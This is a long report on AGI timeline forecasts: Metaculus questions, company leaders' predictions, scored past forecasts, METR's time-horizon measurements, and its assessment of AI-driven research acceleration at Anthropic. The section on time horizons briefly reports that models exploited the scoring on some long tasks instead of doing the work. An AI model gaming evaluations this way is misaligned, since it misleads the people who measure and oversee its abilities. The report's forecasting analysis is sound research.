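Forecasters are well calibrated if the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. If those things really happen 60% of the time, it takes around a hundred resolved questions to detect the error with any confidence, because luck alone will often shift the number out of 100 that happen by five or so in either direction. The main AGI question on Metaculus will resolve only once, and it hasn't yet. The platform's good record on politics and economics is evidence about its AGI forecasts only if forecasting AGI is a similar skill.

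Metaculus has an easier companion question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020). In 2023 its median was January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. That month passed without a resolution, and by late October 2026 the median was September 2027. Half of all events should happen after a good forecaster's median date, so one miss is very weak evidence about calibration. The first quartile in October was 23 September 2026, which had already passed. Either many participants hadn't updated their forecasts, or they thought a qualifying system might already exist but that nobody had shown it met the criteria.

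Rewards for accuracy are also much weaker here, since someone who forecasts AGI for 2050 may wait decades for a score. AI forecasters don't solve the problem either. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that they now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, but that researchers still need to learn how far this success extends to less ordinary ones, such as conditional forecasts. This uncertainty applies to LEAP's AGI date, which is a conditional forecast.

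The groups are also not independent of one another. Some tournament teams in 2022 cited the Metaculus median as a reason for shorter timelines, and Metaculus users now list the AI Futures Project's November 2026 update among the main reasons to expect an earlier date. If several of these forecasts move earlier together, the forecasters may simply have read the same news or one another's forecasts.

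## Public forecasts by company leaders and researchers, and how past forecasts have fared

Most people hear about AGI dates from the heads of AI companies, not from survey reports. These executives choose their own milestones and rarely give probabilities or announce that they have changed their minds. But their forecasts are on the record, so anyone can compare them with what happened.

### What company leaders expect now

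Amodei's latest date depends on AI's scaling laws, the pattern by which models become predictably more capable as companies train them with more compute. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei wrote that if these laws hold "for only a year or two longer", the likely result is "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Counting from the essay's publication in June, that means roughly mid-2027 to mid-2028 for something well beyond AGI. By September, Amodei was calling the pace of progress a warning sign and admitting to not having appreciated how fast AI would move, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026).

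Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, set goals of building an AI assistant with the skills of a research intern by September 2026 and an AI that can do research entirely on its own by March 2028, according to Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman says world “not prepared” as AGI feels close*. The second goal is close to the superhuman AI researcher, though an AI that works alone needn't be better than the best human team. In August 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the company's Astra model, then unreleased, had met the first goal on time. Altman went further and estimated that OpenAI would declare by December that it had achieved AGI internally, according to Latent Space's *OpenAI to reach AGI bar by end-2026* (2026). Both the claim about Astra and the expected AGI declaration rely on OpenAI's assessment of its own systems.

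Altman also talks about the singularity, the point at which AI-driven change outruns people's ability to follow it. In July he claimed that it had arrived, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him as saying on 6 December that "we are on the eve of the singularity". These claims are inconsistent, so they aren't much use for planning.

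Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, gave AGI about a 50% chance of arriving by 2030 in a July 2025 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. In March 2026, Elon Musk, the founder of the AI company xAI, was asked on social media, in effect, whether humanity had three years left. He replied that roughly three years sounded right for AI to surpass human intelligence (Gizchina, *Elon Musk Says AI Will Surpass Human Intelligence Within Three Years*, 2026).

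### Is AGI always "a few years away"?

A common complaint is that executives always promise AGI in a few years. If that were true, their predicted dates would move back by a year each year. Fortune (2024) and Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Predicts AGI by 2026* (2025) reported Musk's earlier forecasts, and Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reported one that Amodei made at Davos in 2025.

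| Speaker | Date of statement | Milestone | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | May 2024 | AGI | 2025 |
| Musk | December 2025 | AGI | Perhaps as soon as 2026 |
| Musk | April 2024 | AI smarter than all humans | By 2029 |
| Musk | March 2026 | AI smarter than all humans combined | 2029 or 2030 |
| Amodei | January 2025 | AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" | 2026 or 2027 |
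| Amodei | June 2026 | "Powerful AI" | Mid-2027 to mid-2028 |

Musk's AGI date largely fits the complaint, since it slipped by at least a year in nineteen months. But his date for AI that surpasses everyone hardly moved in two years. Amodei's window slipped by about six months in seventeen, if "2026 or 2027" means the ends of those years and the two milestones are much the same. The expected wait is therefore getting shorter. Altman's dates haven't slipped so far. In 2025 he told Die Welt that it would be very surprising if, by 2030, there were no models able to do things that people can't (Fortune, 2025). The goals for 2026 and 2028 are consistent with that.

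The forecasts in this record have mostly been somewhat too early. The phrase "always a few years away" describes one of Musk's forecasts but few of the others.

### Inside knowledge and incentives

People who run AI companies have reason to predict that AGI will arrive soon, because they need to attract investors, customers and staff. They are also likely to believe it, since few would have taken the job if they thought AGI was fifty years away. 80,000 Hours accepts both objections but doesn't dismiss the executives' forecasts, because executives see the next generation of models before anyone else and have been among the most accurate about recent progress.

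One reply to the charge of hype is that the same executives now ask for limits on their own industry. In the December podcast, Altman said that confidence in a good outcome from full recursive self-improvement was "not super-high" (Sanders, 2026, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*). He also said that, as a "natural-born tech accelerationist", he found the need for limits hard to accept. This is only modest evidence of sincerity, because a warning that a product may soon be too powerful to control also advertises its power, and a large company can usually bear the cost of new rules more easily than a small rival.

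Forecasts don't divide neatly by employer, so money can't be the main reason these forecasters disagree. Ege Erdil, who works at Google DeepMind, expects one of the longest waits of anyone in this debate. Some of the earliest forecasts for AGI come from people with no AI company to promote, including Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano.

Selection bias is harder to rule out. People at AI companies may be right to expect rapid progress because they have watched several generations of models from the inside, or they may have joined because they already expected it. Asking new employees for their forecasts when they join and again two years later would help separate these explanations.

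### People who changed their minds in 2026

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers for a widely followed podcast, had spent a year and a half arguing that models' inability to learn on the job made them much less useful than they looked. Early in 2026, he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) predicted that AI would be as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and then at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030.

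One reason was measurements of how much AI is already speeding up AI research. The other was AI's progress in mathematics, from struggling with high-school competition problems in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of the field's most famous open questions, in 2026. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's objection that there is little evidence AI can ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. Patel answers that AI solved the prize problem without being able to do either.

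Patel then argues that the missing ability matters less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand things, so an isolated proof may have little value to them. AI companies mostly want a training method that works, even if nobody understands why. Patel's example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, published in 2017. Researchers already knew its central idea, attention, and the AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks somebody could have invented the transformer two years earlier. If much of AI progress comes from combining known ideas and testing the results, AI may be very good at it.

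The weak point is that new training methods are harder to test than formal proofs. A computer can check a proof with certainty, using little compute. A training method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, and finding out takes scarce compute. AI could therefore be superhuman at suggesting experiments and still spend much of its time waiting for them to finish.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) says it is "totally wrong" to conclude that GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work. Patel's forecast depends on AI automating its own development first and acquiring the other abilities afterwards.

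Others besides Patel have named very early dates. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reports that some experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027, and points to AI's acceleration of research and the possibility of a runaway loop. Christiano gives a one-in-three chance that, if nobody slows down, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will arrive within a year, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026). That level of capability is a higher bar than any of the milestones defined at the start.

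Such changes of mind deserve some caution. The programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and "alien tools" two months later, according to Wiblin (2026), who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast. FutureSearch argues that forecasters who can predict which way they will next revise their dates should revise them now. That advice would have been hard to follow, since most well-known forecasters pushed their dates back in 2025 and brought them forward in 2026.

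### Those who expect a longer wait

Erdil disagrees with the shorter forecasts mainly about what happens once AI can do AI research. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil describes a "software-only singularity", in which AI recursively improves itself on a fixed pool of compute and a roughly fixed amount of data for long enough to deliver something like ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence for this is too weak to justify high confidence.

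Erdil puts the chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, and gives 2040 as the median date for full automation. Kokotajlo puts the chance of such AI before 2029 above 50%, and thinks full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027. Erdil still expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

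The two agreed that their probabilities weren't hugely different, and for policy they are right. A government told of a 20% chance of such a system within three years would need a plan almost as urgently as one told of a 50% chance. The difference matters more when weighing the harm from a false alarm, because on Erdil's figures, emergency measures that assume an explosion before 2029 will probably prove premature.

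Other sceptics doubt that language models will lead to AGI. In 2024 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that human-level AI would need to learn how the physical world behaves, and that making language models larger would not achieve this. François Chollet, who designed the ARC reasoning puzzles, argued that language models rely too heavily on patterns from their training data to cope with truly new problems. Even if either is right, AGI could still come early if someone finds the missing method soon. Kokotajlo expects AI to find it by automating AI research, after which limitations such as AI's need for enormous amounts of data should "melt away relatively quickly".

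### Scoring the past eighteen months

In October 2026 Todd compared forecasts from about the previous eighteen months with what had happened. They included Todd's own forecasts, those of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (experts, superforecasters and members of the public), a survey of AI researchers, and statements by company leaders. The superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

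| What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, by end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
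| AI solves a famous open maths problem | About 2054 (median AI researcher, December 2024) | September 2026 |

Todd's two benchmark forecasts were higher than most people's, so the typical panellist missed by more. The maths forecast was out by nearly three decades. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few to predict the progress in maths, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called that prediction "pure fantasy".

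Todd gives two reasons for these errors. AI progress sped up in 2024, and many forecasters assumed it would partly return to the older, slower trend. Todd also misread how benchmark scores grow. A rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, so the same amount of progress may later take a model from 10% to 20%, not to 12%.

Todd's rule of thumb for the executives is that what they said would happen in six months tended to happen in six to eighteen. Allowing Amodei's "year or two" from June 2026 to take up to three times as long gives a range from mid-2027 to mid-2032, most of it before 2031. But the rule comes from short forecasts about products and abilities, and nobody knows whether it holds for AGI.

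Todd's exercise is informal, since Todd chose the examples, counted some loose remarks as forecasts, and used no common scoring rule. The research group Epoch AI looked at a separate set of benchmark forecasts for the end of 2025 and judged them less harshly. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%. For OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, forecasters expected 60% and the best model reached 72.6%. The one large miss was on a cybersecurity test, where forecasters again underestimated the result, this time by 20 percentage points.

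Forecasts also depend heavily on who is asked. One group expected a score of 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025 and was almost exactly right. In August 2025, most of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel expected less than 32% by the end of 2026. The groups may have had different rules about which scores counted, but a gap that large suggests that some panellists hadn't kept up with progress on the benchmark.

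AI researchers have a mixed record. Their forecasts for the specific milestones in Grace's 2016 survey were about right overall, according to a broad summary in Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*. In 2022, however, they expected AI to start writing simple Python code around 2027, as 80,000 Hours points out, but it could do so by 2024 at the latest.

### Forecasts that came too early

Failed predictions of human-level AI are much older than AI companies. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) lists many by the founders of the field. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would become world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. In 1965 Simon expected that within twenty years machines would do any work a person could do. Marvin Minsky said in 1970 that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human was three to eight years away.

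These men were academics with little to sell, so sincere enthusiasm alone can produce a bad forecast. They had no machine that could hold a conversation or write a useful program, whereas today's forecasters can extend measured trends in systems that do both. The old failures are a good reason to distrust confidence about AGI, but they are weak evidence about whether those trends will continue.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts one success among five settled predictions, the forecast that AI would achieve a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The failures were Geoffrey Hinton's forecast that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021, Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by then.

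Five predictions are too few for a success rate, and the sample is biased towards failures. A forecast cannot fail until its deadline passes, so the boldest forecasts, such as those for 2025 rather than 2030, are the first to be counted as misses. The misses also differ in size. By June 2026 Amodei could point out that AI was writing most of the code at major AI companies, so his forecast was early by perhaps a year or two, while Hinton's was wrong by at least five years.

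### From benchmarks to AGI

When AI reaches a benchmark three years earlier than forecast, the forecast date for AGI should also move earlier, but not necessarily by three years. Someone told in 2024 that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem within two years would probably have concluded that AGI would exist by then too. That would have been a poor inference, because AI turned out to need fewer of a great mathematician's abilities than people had assumed, and it still could not do large parts of ordinary work.

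Wiblin attributes the difficulty to the difference between clean and messy tasks. Clean tasks have clear instructions and an answer that someone can check, while messy ones involve unreliable suppliers, missing information and colleagues who want different things. Researchers have few ways to measure progress on messy tasks. Their attempts include simulated vending machine businesses, a "village" of AI agents that organises live events, and a real café and shop where AI managers deal with staff and government paperwork. Wiblin was writing in July, before AI solved the prize problem, but a mathematical proof is about as clean as a task can be, so that success is little evidence of how well AI handles messy work.

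Revenue is better evidence that AI is useful outside tests, because customers have to pay for it. But they will pay for a tool that makes a programmer twice as fast, and a company could earn hundreds of billions of dollars from such tools without completely replacing any programmers. Todd and most other forecasters underestimated revenue but correctly predicted that AI wouldn't have large effects on GDP or employment by now.

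Benchmark results are better evidence about when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive. Much of an AI researcher's job is writing code and running experiments with measurable results, which is far more like a benchmark than managing a shop is. People who underestimated AI's progress in maths and programming have good reason to move their forecast for that milestone earlier, and weaker reason to do the same for AI that can do most jobs.

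## Measurements of AI-driven acceleration and the forecasts built on them

Two measurements are directly relevant to when AI could take over AI research: how long a task AI can complete, and how quickly an AI company is improving its models. METR publishes the best-known estimates of both. In November 2026, its estimate of the speed of improvement led several forecasters to move their dates much earlier.

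### Time horizons

METR calculates time horizons from models' results on a large set of tasks, mostly in software. A typical model nearly always succeeds at tasks that take a person a few minutes and fails more often as tasks get longer. METR fits a curve to the results and finds the task length at which the model would succeed half the time, or 80% of the time in a stricter version. Task length is measured by how long people take, and an AI may finish much sooner, so it is a mistake to read the horizon as the time an AI can work unattended.

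*AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) gives 50% time horizons of 2 seconds for GPT-2 (released in 2019), about 2 hours for o3 (2025) and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (early 2026). METR (2026) originally found that time horizons doubled about every seven months. Since 2023 they have doubled about every 129 days, with a confidence interval of 104 to 158 days, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

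Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the measure for METR on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase each year. A working year is about fifty working weeks, so year-long tasks are between five and six doublings away. AI will complete them in mid-2028 if the present pace continues, or in early 2030 at the older pace of one doubling every seven months.

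Predictions of a slowdown have not come true so far. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, argued that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027 because much of the recent gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. Companies had been quickly raising the share of compute they used for it, which they can't do forever. Growth was still tenfold a year in November, though the forecast also covers 2027.

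The scale is least reliable for the longest tasks. For the version released in January 2026, METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the rest. Metavert adds that METR reviewed the apparent successes on those tasks and judged at least 16% illegitimate because the model had exploited the scoring instead of doing the work.

### What Anthropic reports about its own research

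Time horizons come from tests, but AI companies can also measure their own work. Anthropic published several such figures in *When AI builds itself* in June 2026, including that its engineers were adding eight times as much code per day as in earlier years. Anthropic called this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated the effect of an eightfold increase in code on a researcher's total output. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, every standard economic model Kwa tried gives a gain of more than twofold. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions.

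Tom's Hardware reports more of Anthropic's June figures. Claude, Anthropic's AI, wrote over 80% of the code that the company merged. In May it succeeded on 76% of the hardest and vaguest coding tasks, up 50 percentage points in six months. In an exercise where each new model tries to make training code run faster, the speedup rose from roughly 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. AI does best on tasks with a clear score, like this one, so the result doesn't mean that Anthropic trains models 52 times as fast. Nobody had audited these numbers, and Anthropic published them days after filing to go public.

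In the public version of an August document, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic had become less confident in that judgement because its most concrete tests were too easy to measure further improvement in the latest models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic conceded in the private version that a speed-up of more than two times was plausible, and that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of its indicators.

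### METR's assessment

Anthropic gave METR access from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to study whether AI was accelerating the company's research. METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. They did not try out the unreleased models. METR published the results on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) sets out the main figures.

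Most of the publishable evidence comes from a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines scores on many easy and hard benchmarks into one scale so researchers can compare models released years apart. Anthropic's own version, AECI, includes its unreleased models. METR compared how quickly the scores rose before and after October 2025.

| Estimate | Speed relative to March 2024 to October 2025 |
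|---|---|
| Main AECI analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, and 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |

At 1.9 times the earlier rate, Anthropic made almost as much progress in one year as it previously would have in two. But the confidence interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include or the assumption about how difficulty varies across tasks. Brinsa notes that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well, and at the low end, 1.1, there is hardly any acceleration. The overall judgement also draws on evidence that METR could not publish, and at least one team member did not share that judgement.

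METR has two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Adding unreleased internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. It also made it harder to argue, as a sceptic could from public models alone, that progress was steady except for one large jump when Anthropic released Mythos.

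Progress can speed up for reasons other than AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but guesses that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the extra speed. That share of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would be making progress about 1.7 times as fast. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the causes, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest cause.

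For now, people still direct the work. METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers saw "signs of life". Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. In a companion review of Anthropic's August risk report (2026), METR thought the company's July models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold.

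Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR says it "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, argued that these details could show other laboratories how to go faster. That is plausible, and would be a good reason to withhold them on safety as well as commercial grounds. Still, readers mostly have to trust the two findings that matter most for forecasts, AI's 80% share and the lack of bottlenecks. METR took no payment, but it depends on companies for access and acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions.

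### From doubled progress to tenfold researchers

If AI has doubled the speed of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra estimates that researchers are now about ten times faster. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and saw only the public version. Her estimate has three steps, each with its own assumptions.

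Cotra treats a model's capability as the product of training compute and a "compute multiplier" that reflects better methods. A method that does the same job with a third of the compute has a multiplier of three. Since training compute grew no faster than before, better methods must account for all of the acceleration. If compute and methods each used to contribute one unit of progress, doubling the total from two to four requires three units from methods, so methods must improve three times as fast. If methods used to supply two thirds of progress, they must improve two and a half times as fast. Cotra settles on a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about METR's estimate and about how much of the faster improvement is due to AI.

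Discovering better methods takes both researchers and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally and combine in a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics, so the speed of discovery is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of compute. With no extra compute, researchers must work four times as fast to double the speed of discovery and nine times as fast to triple it.

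The last assumption is that good ideas get harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy ones sooner, while the human workforce grows only at its old rate, so AI must contribute more and more to keep progress at its new speed. Cotra guesses that several months of this would raise the four-to-ninefold figure to roughly tenfold.

A tenfold speed-up in this sense is as if every researcher had ten working days for each day that passes outside. That is worth more than nine extra colleagues per researcher, because colleagues have to coordinate. In informal emoji polls on Anthropic's chat system in October, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about twelve times faster.

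The result depends heavily on the inputs. If AI has multiplied the pace of overall progress by 1.7, and methods previously supplied half of that progress, researchers need to be about 6 times faster, before adjusting for ideas becoming harder to find. If the multiplier is 1.3, they need to be about 2.6 times faster. If progress has doubled but labour counts for two thirds of discovery instead of half, the required speedup is about 5 times, and if labour counts for one third, it is 27 times. In all these cases researchers have sped up by more than model progress has, but the figure of ten is not a measurement.

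Cotra's naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds, leads to superintelligence within a year. In 2020, Cotra made the best-known forecast based on compute, estimating how much would be needed to train a transformative AI, largely by comparison with the human brain, and when somebody could afford it. The median was around 2050. Cotra assumed that algorithms would improve along a fixed trend, without AI speeding up AI research. That feedback is now the main reason for much earlier forecasts.

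### The AI Futures Project's November update

METR's assessment surprised professional forecasters too. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz. The AI Futures Project had updated its own model in August, and even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive, the model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would make progress at least 1.7 times as fast by November.

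Five days after METR published, Lifland and colleagues re-estimated the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher in six ways.

| Method | What it assumes or extends | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | AI's skill at choosing and interpreting experiments keeps improving at the recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | The speed-up that staff report keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
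| Automation levels | The shares of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation keep shifting | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per index point | Each further point of capability adds a larger speed-up than the last | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model | AI can keep accelerating its own progress through software alone | Some time in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | The project's full simulation, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 (median) |

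The two dates for research taste differ because only one calculation allows for uncertainty in its settings. For uplift per index point, the December date is based on the assumption that self-reported speed-ups are accurate, while the July date is based on the assumption that AI did no meaningful automation until a year ago. In Tom Davidson's toy model, superintelligence is about a year away if AI can accelerate its own progress with a fixed amount of compute. The superhuman researcher would have to arrive before then. One reason to expect that milestone sooner than the simple extrapolations suggest is that they leave out the extra speed from further automation. The labour forecast, however, may be too early because it relies on staff reports.

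For the sixth method, the project ran the full model with different settings to simulate many possible futures, and kept only the runs in which AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast in November 2026. In the typical run it kept, AI's research taste already matched the median human researcher's in September, so little remained to be automated. When the project also required the speed-up to be only 1.2 in May, the forecast dates moved later, because a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 over those months is slower than in most of the runs that reach 1.7.

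Filtering the runs makes sense if only the model's settings were wrong. But the model gave the actual outcome less than a 4% chance, so its structure may also be at fault. In that case, the few runs that survived the filter could have reached 1.7 for the wrong reasons and be poor guides to what comes next. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the error but reached no firm conclusion. The agreement between the six methods is also weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them depend on data from Anthropic or on METR's analysis of it.

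All the authors now think a superhuman AI researcher will likely arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave even odds that it would arrive before 2029. The authors also give a 35–65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028. Such a system would easily count as AGI, so their estimates imply an even higher chance of AGI before 2031.

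### How far to trust what staff report

People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. METR ran a trial between February and June 2025 in which experienced programmers took about 20% longer on tasks when they could use AI. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the trial with newer tools. The attempt largely failed because many programmers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. The people most helped by AI were probably the most likely to refuse, so the new data would understate the benefit. Some programmers who did take part ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task had taken.

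Anthropic's own surveys have had similar problems. In late 2025 the company reported a median twofold speed-up among its heaviest users, and a mean above threefold. Hjalmar Wijk, in a thread that wunan quoted on LessWrong, suspected that these figures were inflated. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the staff survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse answer options and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI was as useful as having all staff work four times as fast at everything.

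METR treated the twelvefold figure from the October polls as very loose evidence and based its main estimate on the models' scores and internal data. Cotra's tenfold figure also comes from those scores, so it doesn't depend on the polls, but the labour-uplift forecast does. If staff have always exaggerated by the same factor, the growth rate is still right and the forecast date is only somewhat too early. But if they exaggerate more as they grow fonder of the tools, some of the growth may not be real.

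### A late gain at one company

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argues in a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the acceleration could be real and still have little to do with AI doing research. In 2024 OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast on the public version of the index, around the time the company introduced reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem step by step. Epoch AI, which maintains the index, also found a clear acceleration at that point. Anthropic's models did not begin improving about twice as fast until late 2025.

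Nobody credited the 2024 acceleration to AI agents, which weren't good enough to help much. According to nostalgebraist, if AI-driven research had caused the second acceleration, it should have come on top of the first and made frontier progress four times as fast as it was originally. Instead, each company sped up once. Anthropic may simply have made the same gain from reinforcement learning a year later.

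This explanation fits the public data well and agrees with METR's view that other factors were important in late 2025. METR's reply concerns what has sustained the faster pace since then, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence for that reply. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted the published scores and found that they also fit one large jump with Mythos followed by a slope 1.6 to 1.7 times the earlier one. dprkay guesses that progress was about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and has only recently reached twice the old rate. The error bars are wide enough that noise could also explain part of the pattern.

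More data should settle this. A one-time gain from a new training method should give a steeper straight line that eventually flattens. If AI is increasingly speeding up research, the line should keep getting steeper, and OpenAI and Google should show the same pattern once their own researchers rely on AI as heavily. By early December 2026 there had been too few new models to tell.

### Experiments that still need compute

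Some economists think that the wait for compute to run experiments will prevent faster researchers from producing much faster progress. Cotra's formula rules that out by assumption, since with a square root there is always something to gain from faster researchers. Other formulas have a ceiling:

| How researchers and experiments combine | Discovery speed if researchers are 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Infinitely fast |
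|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's assumption | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| Moderate bottleneck | 2.3 | 3.3 | 4 |
| Strong bottleneck | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

These illustrative figures come from a standard formula for combining two equally important inputs, (½*L*^−*p* + ½)^(−1/*p*), where *L* is the speed of researchers and compute stays fixed. The strong bottleneck uses *p* = 1, the moderate one uses *p* = ½, and Cotra's assumption is the limit as *p* approaches zero.

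Davidson (*Updates from METR report*, 2026) argues that METR's estimate disproves the strong view, because progress roughly doubled without faster growth in compute, which could not have happened if compute were already the limit. Under the strong bottleneck in the table, discovery can at most double in speed, while Cotra's first step needs a factor of two to three. Davidson accepts that a bottleneck could still appear later, and always considered that the most plausible version of the objection.

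In the moderate row, making researchers ten times faster speeds up discovery 2.3 times. If methods previously supplied half of all progress, overall progress becomes about 1.7 times as fast, which matches the estimate of AI's present effect. But even infinitely fast researchers could make overall progress only 2.5 times as fast as it was originally. The acceleration so far is therefore compatible with both an explosion and a plateau not far above the present speed.

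Davidson adds another possible limit, which is that some methods may work only in very large training runs, so researchers would discover them only as fast as the runs grew. METR found no foreseeable bottleneck, which counts against both possible limits, but its analysis of the bottlenecks is redacted.

### Judgement and messy work

AI is still much weaker at deciding what to do than at doing it. In their November update, METR's researchers asked models to design new tests of AI systems, which is part of the researchers' own work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff found none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, and it may take months to learn whether a research direction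 was a good choice.

These results fit badly with the filtered AI Futures Model, whose typical run has AI reaching the research taste of a median researcher in September 2026. Both can be right, because designing evaluations differs from choosing training experiments, where results come back sooner. But the discrepancy is a reason to doubt the February 2027 date in particular.

People can supply the missing judgement for a while, but this limits how much AI can speed up their work. If a researcher used to spend a tenth of the day on decisions that AI can't make, instant help with everything else would make them at most ten times faster. Cotra estimates that the present speed-up is roughly tenfold. To go much further, AI would have to take over some of those decisions. If Patel is right about how AI research advances, it may not need very good judgement to do so.

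Real research is also messier than METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from METR's benchmark with data on AI's performance on actual work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Benchmarks overstate performance on software projects too, though by less. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* mentions that maintainers rejected half of the code changes that had passed a popular benchmark's tests, because of poor quality or broken conventions.

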